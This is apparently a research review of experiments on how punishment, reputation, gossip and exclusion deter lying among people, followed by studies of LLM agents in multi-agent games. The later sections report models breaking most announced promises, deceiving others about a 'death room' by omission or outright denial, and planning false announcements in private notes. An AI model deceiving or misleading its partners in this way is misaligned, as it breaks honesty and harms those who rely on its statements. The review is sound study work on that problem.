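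When receivers responded to actual moves, senders who broke a promise averaged 6.4 units, about the same as those who kept one. Senders who announced the selfish move and then made it averaged about 9. Punishment therefore removed the profit from lying, but not from making a selfish move that had been announced.

Peeters, Vorsatz and Walzl found the same distinction among 160 students in Maastricht (*Truth, trust, and sanctions*, 2011). In their game, the sender told the receiver which of two equally likely states had occurred. The receiver earned 5 units if she then chose correctly and 1 if she didn't, and the sender got the rest of the 6 units. She could therefore lose by believing a lie or by disbelieving the truth. When receivers could punish the sender by reducing both payoffs to zero, they punished 47% of the lies they had believed but only 15% of the truths they had disbelieved.

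A third of the participants did most of this punishing. They punished 92% of the lies they had believed, while the others punished 15%. As senders in rounds without punishment, they told the truth 64% of the time, compared with 49% for the others. *An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender-Receiver Game* (Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, 2004) had already found that the people who paid to punish liars were also unusually truthful. Similarly, in Brandts and Charness's game, only 11% of those who broke a promise punished a broken promise when the roles were reversed, compared with 41% of the rest. A minority who dislike lies do the enforcement that self-interested players would leave to others. A population of LLM agents will have such a minority only if developers or owners create it.

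Bystanders also punish lies that don't harm them. Peeters and colleagues cite an experiment by Xiao in which 19 of 27 third parties punished only false messages. In *Nudging enforcers*, Dimant and Gesche (2023) asked 1,240 US participants how heavily they would fine someone who had overstated a die roll to improve his chance of beating his teammate to a bonus. The fines depended on the size of the lie and on whether it created an unfair advantage or evened the odds. Participants tended to punish more after learning that most people reported truthfully or thought it right to do so. Fining cost them nothing, so the experiment does not show how much they would have paid to punish a liar.

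### More trust than truth

People's willingness to punish lies doesn't necessarily make senders more truthful. Peeters and colleagues randomly assigned participants to play 60 rounds of a game with or without punishment. For the next 40 rounds, participants chose which game to play.

| | Assigned: no punishment | Assigned: punishment | Chosen: no punishment | Chosen: punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
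| True messages | 54% | 58% | 55% | 62% |
| Messages believed | 56% | 73% | 50% | 86% |
| Average payoff | 3.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.42 |

The possibility of punishment clearly raised trust, but the increases in truthfulness were too small to rule out chance. With 73% of messages believed and 47% of believed lies punished, a lie still earned the sender more than the truth, about 2.2 on average compared with 1.9. Receivers would have had to punish about 56% of believed lies to remove the difference. Their greater trust made the difference harder to remove, because a lie is more profitable when more people believe it.

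When participants could choose between a game with punishment and one without, they picked the one without 70% of the time. Those who punished frequently chose each game about equally often, while the others chose the one with punishment only a fifth of the time. When the others entered that game, they told the truth in 42% of their messages. The game with punishment attracted people who valued honesty, but the trust it created also gave liars more opportunities to deceive.

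Payoffs fell by 17% in the assigned rounds with punishment. The players always divided 6 units, so honesty could not increase the total and punishment could only reduce it. But in trade, a true claim can save money by keeping a buyer from ordering a part that doesn't fit, and this saving could pay for some enforcement.

According to Behnk and colleagues, Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz also found more trust but no significant increase in truth-telling when receivers could punish. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz later let senders pay to stay silent instead of lying or telling the truth, and punishment again did not reduce deception (*Enjoy the Silence*, 2009).

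### Penalties that cost the punisher nothing

In those games, a receiver had to give up everything she had earned in the round to punish a liar. Behnk and colleagues instead let receivers punish for free. If a receiver had accepted a false recommendation and then learned that it was false, she could cut the sender's payoff to €2. The experimenters also varied the chance that she would learn of the lie. Their reported percentages and regression estimates give these shares of honest messages, with 30 or 32 senders in each group that faced punishment:

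| Chance of discovery | Lie earns €1, costs receiver €1 | Lie earns €1, costs receiver €10 | Lie earns €10, costs receiver €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, but no punishment | 31% | 38% | 14% |
| 100% | 87% | 80% | 70% |
| 50% | 88% | 78% | 66% |
| 25% | 57% | 40% | 23% |
| 10% | 77% | 67% | 27% |

The threat worked well when the chance of discovery was 50% or 100%. A sender who cared only about money and expected the receiver to believe him would stop telling the €1 lie once the chance of punishment reached 25%, and the €10 lie once it reached 77%. Many senders were more cautious. Even with a 10% chance of discovery, 77% were honest when the lie was worth €1 and cost the receiver the same. When it was worth €10, only 27% were honest, and the difference from the 14% who were honest without punishment could be due to chance. Such a low chance of discovery seems to have deterred small lies much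 better than large ones, though even the largest gain was only about what a participant earned in the whole session.

Honesty was lower when the risk of punishment was 25% than when it was 10%, although a greater risk should deter more. Behnk and colleagues suggest that senders may dread being punished for deception, or give too much weight to small risks. Neither explains the drop at 25%, which may be due to sampling chance, since each group had about 30 senders.

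Receivers also accepted more messages when they could punish senders, and their trust did not differ significantly with the chance that a lie would be discovered. They did not know how much the sender could gain by lying. When the chance of discovery was 25% and the sender could gain €10, fewer than one message in four was honest, but being able to punish still encouraged receivers to believe the messages.

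Behnk and colleagues' review of earlier experiments suggests that punishment deters lying when it is severe and cheap to impose. In a 2009 experiment by Church and Kuang, the receiver could pay 10 to take 25 from an adviser who had at least 100. This option reduced the bias in the advice only when receivers knew from the start that the adviser had a conflict of interest. In a 2013 experiment by Xiao, a third party could halve the sender's earnings for free, and this reduced deception. The effect disappeared when the third party profited from punishing, but a later experiment restored it by requiring punishers to justify their decisions. A marketplace that rewards agents for exposing liars might therefore need to make them publish their evidence.

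### When the evidence can be wrong

In all of these games, any evidence the receiver got of a lie was correct. Extreme punishments would be riskier if that evidence could be wrong, and *Extreme (and non-extreme) punishments in sender-receiver games with judicial error* (2023) tested this with 102 students in Taiwan. The sender knew a secret number (1, 3 or 5) and in most rounds earned the most if the receiver chose a number two higher than the secret one. Afterwards the receiver saw a signal of the secret number that could be too low, with an error rate of 20% or 5%, so an honest sender could appear to have exaggerated.

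Senders lied in 51% of rounds without punishment and 49% with it. Receivers still followed the messages more closely once they could punish, and the correlation between message and action rose from 0.53 to 0.66. All participants played 30 rounds without punishment first, so practice may account for part of this change. But Peeters and colleagues found a similar change with random assignment.

With the 20% error rate, a receiver could pay 4 to fine the sender 18 in one version and pay 12 to fine him 54 in another. The larger fine exceeded the most a sender could gain by exaggerating, but receivers imposed it after only 12% of apparent lies, compared with 25% for the smaller fine. Tripling the fine therefore raised the expected penalty for an apparent lie only from 4.5 to 6.5. In a third version, a receiver could pay 300 to make the sender guess a die roll and lose all his earnings if he guessed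 wrong. Receivers did this after 3% of apparent lies.

The experimenters interpret this decline as concern about harming innocent people. But the cost of punishing also rose with each penalty, which could explain the decline too. When the error rate for the harshest penalty fell from 20% to 5%, participants used it on only 5% of apparent lies, up from 3%, which suggests that cost mattered a good deal. But lying fell by 7 percentage points in this more accurate version.

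Receivers punished truthful senders 14 times in the whole experiment. Seven of these senders had a reason to lie in the next round, and six of them lied. That rate is higher than usual, but seven cases are far too few to show that unjust punishment causes lying. At the end, 71% of participants said they would rather play the game without punishment.

### A liar's record and an informer's

A bad name works more slowly than a fine, because it hurts the liar in later dealings. Brandts and Charness describe an experiment by Boles and colleagues (2000) in which the same two people bargained repeatedly. Those who learned that their partner had deceived them were more likely to reject his later offers, but the deceivers did not make substantially better ones. Brandts and Charness also describe an experiment by Sell and Wilson (1997) in which participants announced how much they would contribute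 to a joint project. Most promised more than they gave, but they did so less often when they could check one another's conduct. The announcements increased cooperation only when such checks were possible.

Kimbrough and Rubin (2013) compared records and sanctions directly. Their participants sent messages before each of ten rounds of a game in which one player had to trust another with money. In some groups, a victim could pay to take a case to a jury, which could make the deceiver pay what he owed plus the cost of the case. Some groups also received information about members' past behaviour. According to Behnk and colleagues, the jury reduced deception from the start, while shared information helped players build reputations over time. The jury and the shared information each made the other more effective. A sanction may therefore be most useful while agents are new and have no reputation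 to lose.

A record can also discourage people from exposing lies. In Reuben and Stephenson (2012), *Nobody Likes a Rat*, 192 students played in groups of up to three. Each member drew a random number as their true earnings, then stated a figure, and the experimenter paid them the stated amount. The others in the group saw both numbers. If anyone reported the group, all members who had overstated their earnings lost three times the excess. Members earned nothing for reporting, and a lie took no money from the others. Lying was profitable only if the chance of a report was below one in three.

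A computer assigned half the participants to groups, and enough of them reported lies to make lying largely unprofitable in the average group. In the other half, groups voted on whether to admit people who had lost their places. Voters could see whether each candidate had reported lies and whether the experimenter had fined them for lying. They generally rejected people who had reported lies, even in groups where nobody lied, and some groups preferred liars. Reporting became less common and lying more common.

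Dishonest groups had a financial reason to exclude informers. Two members who both claimed the maximum earned 225 points each, while members of an honest group of three could expect 150. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that honest people may also avoid informers because they know they might be tempted to lie one day. Under Stern Judging, exposing a liar would earn someone a good name, but these voters treated it as a reason to exclude them.

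The money in this game came from the experimenter, so group members lost nothing by tolerating one another's lies. Buyers do lose when suppliers lie to them, so they would have more reason to welcome an agent that exposes dishonest suppliers. An association of suppliers that all overstate their environmental records would have the same reason as Reuben and Stephenson's dishonest groups to keep that agent out.

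## Experiments with people: gossip, third-party punishment and exclusion

Experiments on gossip, third-party punishment and exclusion nearly always use games about sharing money, so they mainly measure cooperation. Truthfulness can be measured only in those where participants write messages about one another, and only some experimenters checked those messages against the facts.

### Gossip in place of observation

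Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, tested how well gossip can replace direct knowledge of someone's record. In 11 groups of 12, students played the donation game, with help costing €1.25 and worth €2. After six rounds, the students looked at one another's decisions and wrote comments of up to 50 characters. Donors then had to decide whether to help a partner after seeing the partner's six decisions, one comment, or three comments by different students. The lines that Sommerfeld and colleagues fitted to the results give these rates of helping:

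| What the donor saw | Partner had helped once in six rounds | Partner had helped every time |
|---|---|---|
| All six decisions | 37% | 80% |
| One comment | 26% | 75% |
| Three comments | 16% | 84% |

Comments alone steered help towards generous students, and three comments did so better than one. Comments also seem to have worked better than direct observation of the record, but that result is uncertain because each fitted line rests on six averages, some from few students, and the line for direct observation was not statistically significant.

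The students had no reason to lie, and their comments closely followed the records they had seen. The experimenters also supplied comments and attributed them to other students, to test how much a single dissenting comment matters. Donors helped 71% of the time after two positive comments and one negative, 47% after one of each, and 32% after one positive and two negative. Sommerfeld and colleagues conclude that one inaccurate comment has little effect as long as most gossip is accurate.

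However, a computer had picked these comments at random, so the majority comments were no more informative about the partner than the dissenting one, yet donors still followed them. This habit protects an honest supplier from one slanderer but would leave it vulnerable to two working together.

Gossip can also sway people who already have the facts. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with 126 students, donors who saw a partner's full record helped 62% of the time. When the experimenters added a made-up comment about that record, the rate rose to 75% if the comment was positive and fell to 50% if it was negative.

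### False gossip that still works

Fonseca and Peters (2017), in *Will Any Gossip Do?*, compared what people wrote with what had happened. They had 288 people play 15 rounds of a trust game in networks of 12. An investor with 10 units could send any number of them to a trustee. The software multiplied the amount by three or six, and the trustee could return any amount. In one version, the investor then described the trustee's conduct to the trustee's next investor. In other versions, investors received either an accurate summary from the software or no information.

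About 20% of the messages contained at least one false statement, and 53% of the investors sent at least one such message. Investors misstated 11–12% of the facts when writing to each other but only 4% when writing to the experimenter, so carelessness explains only some of the errors. When a trustee had returned 10% or less of what he received, 31% of the messages about him made him look worse than he was. For other trustees, the share was 10–15%. About half of the investors who admitted lying said they had exaggerated to punish someone.

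These false reports did little damage to cooperation. By the last five rounds, investors who exchanged messages sent more than those who had no information, and about as much as those who read accurate summaries. Their trustees returned about twice as large a share as trustees whom nobody could report on. Investors reacted less strongly to other investors' messages than to the software's summaries, especially at first, but the trustees did not take advantage of this.

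A fourth version raised each investor's chance of receiving a message about the wrong trustee to 50%. Trust then fell to a level that Fonseca and Peters could not distinguish from trust with no messages. They write in their abstract that trust was higher than without communication, but their detailed results support this only for trustworthiness, meaning that trustees still returned more than they did when nobody could report them. The prospect of gossip may therefore restrain people even when readers have good reason to doubt it. Fonseca and Peters note that Fehr and Sutter (2016) also found a benefit from unreliable gossip, in a design where 20% of messages went astray and the writer was an uninvolved observer.

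The investors in that experiment gained nothing by misleading each other, but buyers in a market may compete. *Truth, Lies, and Gossip* (Peters and Fonseca, 2020) added competition to a similar game with 320 people in groups of 16. In half the groups, investors were split into two teams, and each member of the higher-earning team received a bonus of 5 Australian dollars. The last column shows how many more tokens, out of 10, investors sent to a trustee reported to have returned half of what he received than to one reported to have returned nothing.

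| Writer and reader | Messages containing a lie | Extra tokens sent after the better report |
|---|---|---|
| No competition | 19–21% | 5.2 |
| Competing, same team | 20% | 3.4 |
| Competing, opposite teams | 43% | 1.7 |

Investors lied to rivals twice as often as to teammates, and readers gave rivals' messages less weight. Yet competition did not significantly reduce the amount that investors sent or the share that trustees returned, which was 34% with competition and 37% without. This may be partly because nobody told the trustees that the investors were competing, so the trustees had no reason to think that a good record had become less valuable. A supplier that knows its customers are rivals might well behave differently. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* also suggests that the writer's motive matters more than these averages imply.

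Another explanation, from Peters and Fonseca, is that some lies preserve the useful part of the message. In their terms, an investor exaggerates by making a bad trustee sound worse or a good one sound better, and misrepresents by making a bad trustee sound good or a good one sound bad. Among investors who explained their lies, those who misrepresented a trustee said they wanted to harm the reader, while those who exaggerated said they wanted to help the reader or to reward or punish the trustee. Without competition, a trustee's later treatment depended more on his past conduct when messages were exaggerated than when they were true.

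An exaggeration of this kind supports cooperation but is still a lie. Suppose a buyer's agent reports that a delivery was three weeks late when it was one week late. Other buyers would still be right to choose a punctual supplier over this one, but they would be wrong to choose a supplier that is always two weeks late. Software that averages numerical ratings could make the same error. A rise in cooperation is therefore poor evidence that the reports behind it are true.

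Readers might keep gossip accurate by refusing to deal with those who write false reports. Fonseca and Peters, in *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, asked 82 people in Britain to imagine receiving a message about a trustee, seeing what he actually returned, and then deciding how many of 10 tokens to entrust to the writer. Compared with a writer who told the truth about the same kind of trustee, they would have sent:

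- 2.2 fewer tokens to one who made a good trustee sound bad;
- 1.5 fewer to one who made a bad trustee sound good;
- 0.6 fewer to one who made a bad trustee sound worse;
- 0.3 fewer to one who made a good trustee sound better, a difference small enough to be chance.

Participants would also have sent about one token less to a writer who truthfully described a bad trustee than to one who truthfully described a good one. They had no financial reason for this, unlike the voters who rejected informers in Reuben and Stephenson's experiment. A buyer's agent that exposes bad suppliers could therefore be penalized for bringing bad news, even in a market where everyone is honest.

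These choices were hypothetical. In a second study, people interacted repeatedly in the laboratory. They were more inclined to believe honest gossip than dishonest gossip, and they favoured writers they believed to be honest. But writers who had actually been honest did not always receive better treatment.

### Bystanders who pay to punish

*Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) reports the best-known experiment on costly punishment. It put 240 students into groups of four that shared the proceeds of a common fund. In the rounds with punishment, a member could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another. The experimenters reshuffled the groups each round so that nobody met the same person twice, which meant that punishers could not profit from a target's improvement. Over six rounds with punishment, 84% of the students punished someone at least once, and about a third did so more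 than five times. Contributions rose over time when punishment was possible and fell when it was not.

These punishers were victims, because the free riding had cost them money. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, tested bystanders. One participant had 100 points and could share them with a second, who had none. A third, the bystander, started with 50 points and could pay 1 to deduct 3 from the first. Almost two thirds of bystanders paid to punish an unequal division, and they paid more the more unequal it was. In another game, up to about 60% punished a player who had failed to cooperate with a partner. Victims who had the same option punished much more severely.

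A far smaller share of bystanders may pay to punish outside this design. The third participant watches one unfair act and is then asked how many points to deduct, which makes punishing look like the purpose of the exercise. *Do Humans Really Punish Altruistically?* (Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough, 2013) removed this and other features that could have produced the earlier results. Victims of unfairness still punished, but witnesses did not. The witnesses envied the unfair person's gains rather than feeling moral anger. A second experiment suggested that people who decide in advance how they would respond overestimate how angry they will be. A follow-up, *The Unresponsive Avenger* (Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough, 2018), reported five experiments that used insults instead of money. People punished a stranger who had insulted them and, to a lesser degree, one who had insulted a friend.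 They punished on behalf of another stranger in only one of the five experiments.

Other experiments also suggest that punishers often act in their own interest. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) tested whether punishment evolved to uphold group norms or to increase the punisher's own gains from cooperation. Wherever the two theories led to different predictions, participants' behaviour matched the second. *Self-serving reward and punishment* (Chen, Lian and Zheng, 2023) found that when third parties were given a stake in the outcome, their rewards and punishments departed from what people considered legitimate. A supplier's competitor would have such a stake.

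Some people seem to punish from principle. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, compared people who rejected unfair offers made to them. Those who also paid to punish unfairness towards others were generous in several unrelated games, while those who did not were selfish. The generous group resembles the minority who did most of the punishing of lies in Peeters and colleagues' experiment.

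It is well established that victims will pay to punish, but much less certain that uninvolved strangers will, so a reputation system for AI agents shouldn't depend on third-party punishment.

### Punishing cooperators, and hitting back

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011), a meta-analysis of 187 effect sizes, found that punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations on average and rewards raised it by 0.51. The difference between the two could have been due to chance.

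The effect of punishment on cooperation varies widely between places. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with similar groups of students in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, participants punished almost only free riders, but in others they punished the most generous members as heavily as the least generous. In some cities, this removed the benefit of punishment. Punishment of generous members was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against cheating the public. In a meta-analysis of 83 studies from 18 societies, Balliet and Van Lange (2013) found that punishment increased cooperation more in societies where people generally trust one another.

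People who punish cooperators may be taking revenge on those they suspect of having punished them, but some seem to object to generosity itself. In *Justine Effect*, Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014) studied 118 players in groups of 12 whose membership changed every round, which makes personal revenge difficult. Some players still punished the members who gave the most. Competitors may likewise punish a supplier that makes them look bad by disclosing every failed test.

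In most of these games, the target cannot find out who imposed a punishment or cannot respond. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games*, let targets punish their punishers, and they retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators then became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all. Some of the retaliation seems to have been meant to discourage further punishment. In a market for AI agents, concealing accusers' names would protect them from retaliation but also make false accusers harder to identify.

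In theory, people would keep punishing free riders if they were punished themselves for failing to do so. Kiyonari and Barclay found no such punishment in the three experiments in *Cooperation in social dilemmas* (2008). Participants did not punish members who had left free riders alone, and they neither rewarded members who had punished free riders nor thought better of them. They did reward members who had rewarded cooperators, and they punished members who gave no rewards. So a marketplace that wants its members to expose liars will probably have to pay them itself, since other members are unlikely to do so unprompted.

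### Gossip and punishment compared

Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, tested the two methods in one design. They recruited 265 Americans online and assigned them to play four rounds of a common-fund game with gossip, with punishment, with both or with neither. The groups had four members, who changed every round. Members who could gossip sent free notes about one another to future partners. Those who could punish paid 1 point to take 3. Each row below averages over the presence and absence of the other option:

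| Option | Contribution per round, out of 10 | Total earnings over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip possible | 7.4 | 64.3 |
| Gossip not possible | 6.4 | 55.9 |
| Punishment possible | 7.2 | 55.2 |
| Punishment not possible | 6.6 | 65.0 |

The increase in contributions with gossip was of borderline statistical significance, and the increase with punishment was far from significant. Compared with groups that had neither option, gossip alone raised contributions by 0.38 standard deviations and punishment alone by 0.17. These estimates are too imprecise to show that gossip encourages cooperation better than punishment does.

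The difference in earnings is clearer, because every punishment destroyed 4 points. Groups that could both gossip and punish earned about 13 points more per member than groups that could only punish, and Wu and colleagues found that people punished less when they could also gossip. But the short game favoured gossip, because punishment usually takes time before its benefits outweigh its losses. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that punishment does better over longer periods, and in their experiment, contributions with punishment began to exceed those without it only in the last two rounds.

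After the fourth round, everyone played a trust game in which nobody could gossip or punish. Those who had been able to gossip earlier sent 7.9 of their 10 points and returned 40% of what they received, while the rest sent 6.4 points and returned 32%. Earlier punishment made no significant difference. The participants may have formed a habit or come to think better of people in general. An AI agent that starts each task with no memory of the last one would not keep such a habit or opinion.

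Wu and colleagues did not report how accurate the notes were. The people who wrote them also had little to gain by lying, since the changing groups kept them from meeting the people they wrote about. The result therefore applies to gossip that is free and largely disinterested. Fonseca and Peters cite an experiment by Pfeiffer and colleagues (2012) in which cooperation was substantially lower when players could buy and sell good reputations between rounds.

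### Exclusion

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, let people act on gossip by excluding others. Their 216 participants played three games of six rounds each in groups of four, and no two people were grouped together twice in the same game. Each member received 10 points a round and could put any number of them into a fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. In the second game, members could send a note about one person to that person's next group. In the third, the next group could also read the notes and exclude someone for a round if at least two members voted to do so.

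| Game | Average contribution over six rounds, out of 60 | Trend over the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No gossip | 17.5 | Falling |
| Gossip | 29.8 | Falling |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.9 | Rising |

The last figure counts excluded members as contributing nothing, and they missed 15% of rounds, so those who played gave more than that. Even in the first round, before anyone could be voted out, participants contributed 6.8 points in the third game, compared with 6.0 in the second and 4.9 in the first. The threat of exclusion alone had some effect, but most of the difference developed later, as contributions declined in the other two games.

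Feinberg and colleagues did not test exclusion without gossip. It would have been almost useless in their design, because voters knew nothing about strangers except what the notes told them. They also did not score the notes for accuracy. Three coders judged only whether each note was positive, negative or neutral. The less a member had contributed relative to the group, the more negative the notes were and the more likely the next group was to vote that member out. No group ever excluded its most generous member, whereas people in some of the cities Herrmann and colleagues studied punished generous members. The tone of the notes therefore generally matched members' contributions, although individual notes may have been exaggerated.

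Excluded members contributed 2.9 points more on their return than they had before, whereas other members' contributions rose by only 0.3 over the same period. In three of the four comparisons, the returning members' contributions did not differ significantly from everyone else's. This suggests that exclusion reformed them, but some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, because groups excluded people after unusually low contributions, which had more room to rise than to fall. Feinberg and colleagues point out that in some earlier studies, excluded people became less cooperative. They attribute their own result to the size of the penalty. Excluded members earned nothing for a round and could rejoin in the next, so cooperating was clearly the best way to avoid another loss. A supplier banned for good would have no such reason to improve, and would do better to return under a new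 name.

The rules also kept the cost of exclusion low for those who voted for it. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 instead of 2 when three members played, so each contributed point still returned half a point to every member. Excluding someone therefore cost each of the others half of what that person would have contributed, or nothing if the person would have contributed nothing. Even so, groups in the third game at first earned less than groups in the other games, because they sometimes excluded people who would have contributed. Individual earnings in the third game overtook those in the other games by the fifth round, and group earnings did so by the sixth. Boycotting a useful supplier costs more, so the benefits may take longer to exceed the cost.

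Several teams have found, in different games, that people cooperate more when others can report on them, so that result is fairly firm. The extra benefit of exclusion in this design was large, but the evidence comes from participants at one university over six rounds. In all of these games, members could see exactly what others had done before writing about them, whereas a lie is harder to recognise.

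## Experiments with AI agents: how often they lie, and whether repetition cures it

The simplest check on lying is that the same partners will meet again and remember what happened. The behavior of LLM agents that meet only once is a useful baseline for judging how much this check reduces lying.

### One meeting

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* provides such a baseline for promises. It tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games for groups of three to five:

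- Diner's Dilemma: diners split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. The expensive one is always better for the person ordering it and worse for the group.
- El Farol Bar: each agent goes to a bar or stays at home, and the bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go.
- Volunteer's Dilemma: at least one agent must give up a small gain, or all who held back suffer a large loss.
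- Tragedy of the Commons: each agent catches up to five fish, and nobody gets any if the total exceeds three per agent.
- Public Goods: each agent puts up to five tokens into a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally.
- Weakest Link: each agent chooses a level of costly effort, and the lowest level sets everyone's reward.

Each model received a prompt listing what it and the others had publicly announced, then said what it would actually do. Models broke 56.6% of their promises on average, with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

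The researchers chose the promises themselves and used every possible promise equally often. An agent that ignored its promises would therefore have broken half of them in the three games with two options and five sixths in the three games with six options, or 67% overall. GPT-5-mini broke 67% and GPT-5 broke 64%, so their promises made almost no difference to what they did. This fits the models' explanations for 20,428 broken promises, which another model, GPT-5.1, scored. About half of the explanations did not mention the promise. The models called the choice a lie or a broken promise, or reasoned strategically about it, in only 16% of them.

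Models broke a promise 73% of the time when doing so could benefit them without harming the group, and 38% of the time when it could benefit them at the group's expense. These figures assume that everyone else kept their promises.

Some of the assigned promises were also foolish. In one case with three agents, the model was assigned a promise to catch two fish and the others promises to catch four each. Together they would have caught ten, exceeding the limit of nine and leaving everyone with nothing. Catching one fish instead broke the model's promise but kept the total within the limit. The 56.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often agents break promises they have chosen themselves.

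In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested newer models' honesty about facts of the world instead of promises. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which earns an agent 2 points if it is alone in the room and fewer if it shares. The fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses 1 point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone has been told.

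The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 games. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, and a developer's more capable models were not more honest than its less capable ones. However, Casey and colleagues count silence as deception if the agent does nothing to help the others avoid the death room. They classified only one game as involving a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge, and three as involving a false offer to take the death room. The two Claude models usually suggested the death room to another agent, while Grok mostly kept quiet or endorsed a plan that sent someone there. The researchers also told the informed agent in the prompt that its knowledge was secret, and told all agents to maximise their scores, which may have made deception seem like part of the game.

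In another version, all the agents knew that one of them was informed, but not which one. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to zero in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% in Claude Opus 5. But the number of games classified as containing a false statement rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of these the informed agent denied having the information. Casey and colleagues suggest that the other agents' questions forced it to choose between telling the truth and lying outright. The threat of questions can therefore discourage omissions, which are otherwise hard to punish, but it can also turn some of them into lies.

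Models modified to be more honest also did worse in the games. Casey and colleagues modified an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, in two ways intended to make it more honest. One method cut its rate of deception from 86% to zero and the other cut it to 6%, but the share of games in which it got a food room to itself fell from 80% to 27% and 37% respectively. They attribute this drop mainly to the honesty itself, though they could not rule out some loss of ability. An owner would have a reason not to modify an agent this way unless honesty brought some later reward.

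### Ten rounds with the same partners

Repeated dealings could provide that reward. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had agents play the same six games for ten rounds in groups of five, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. This time the agents chose their own announcements. Each round had four steps:

1. Each agent writes a private plan, stating what it intends to do and what it will announce.
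2. The agents announce their moves in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements.
3. Each agent sees all the announcements and privately chooses its move.
4. Everyone sees all the moves and payoffs. Each agent gives every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 and a short assessment, which become part of the prompt for its next plan.

The experiment covered 126 conditions, with 20 runs of each. In 18 of them, all five agents used the same model. The table shows how often those agents broke their announcements over all ten rounds, with the rates for the first and last rounds in brackets:

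| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (90 → 92) | 26.7% (100 → 21) | 98.4% (96 → 98) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (46 → 43) | 36.6% (39 → 27) | 98.6% (100 → 99) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (10 → 33) | 61.9% (60 → 58) | 65.7% (98 → 70) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (86 → 71) | 53.8% (95 → 41) | 10.1% (31 → 7) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (97 → 5) | 19.8% (100 → 8) | 87.6% (89 → 90) |
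| Weakest Link | 15.3% (57 → 11) | 0% (0 → 0) | 25.0% (72 → 10) |

No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude always did what it announced in Weakest Link, where an agent gains nothing by misleading the others, but it went back on most of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

Averaged over the 18 combinations, agents broke 70% of their announcements in the first round, 50% in the second and 44% in the tenth. Repetition helped, mostly after a single round, but its effect varied widely. Shi and colleagues describe four patterns. Some agents learned quickly. In Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke 100% of its announcements in the first round and 6% in the second, then between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Others improved gradually, as every model did in Weakest Link except Claude, which was already honest. GPT-5.2 did not improve in Diner's Dilemma, where it broke 90–100% of its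 announcements throughout. In Volunteer's Dilemma it got worse, breaking 10% at first and about a third from the fourth round on.

Everyone saw every broken announcement at once, so the chance of discovery in the condition for truth was 100%, and undetected lies can't explain the lack of improvement in some games. Future rounds may also have been worth enough to favor honesty. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each earns 3. One who switches to the expensive dish earns 6.8 in that round, but if the others then do the same, everyone earns 2 from then on. An agent that expected at least four more rounds would earn more by keeping its word.

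However, in the prompts they published, Shi and colleagues never tell the agents that another round is coming. After the first round, agents could infer this from their notes on earlier dealings, but they were not told to consider future payoffs. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how agents react to past lies than of whether the prospect of future business deters lying.

### Honest about selfish plans

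Agents that stop lying do not necessarily start cooperating. In Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish in practically every round. At first they announced the cheap one, but later they usually announced the expensive one. They still earned 2 each per round.

The payoffs in the Public Goods game show a similar change for GPT-5.2. Agents earn 5 tokens if nobody contributes, and half a token more for each token the group contributes on average. By the last round, GPT-5.2 agents broke only 5% of their announcements but earned 5.03, so they were contributing almost nothing and announcing it truthfully. Claude became more honest and more cooperative. Its payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which implies an average contribution of about two tokens out of five.

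Llama did the opposite of GPT-5.2. In Diner's Dilemma, its agents broke 98% of their announcements, nearly always by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99, almost the full reward for cooperation. The false announcements did not lower anyone's payoff, although the agents gave one another an average trust score of only 1.07 out of 5. In this game, the Llama agents would rank above the Claude agents on payoffs but far below them on how often they kept their announcements.

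The private plans help show whether a broken promise was false from the start or abandoned later. When GPT-5.2 and Llama broke announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, they had almost always written beforehand that they would announce one dish and order the other. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were planned this way. It usually changed its move after hearing the others, perhaps because someone else had offered to volunteer. If several agents do this at once, nobody volunteers. The GPT-5.2 agents lost 0.73 per round on average, whereas a single reliable volunteer would have given the group an average gain of 0.8.

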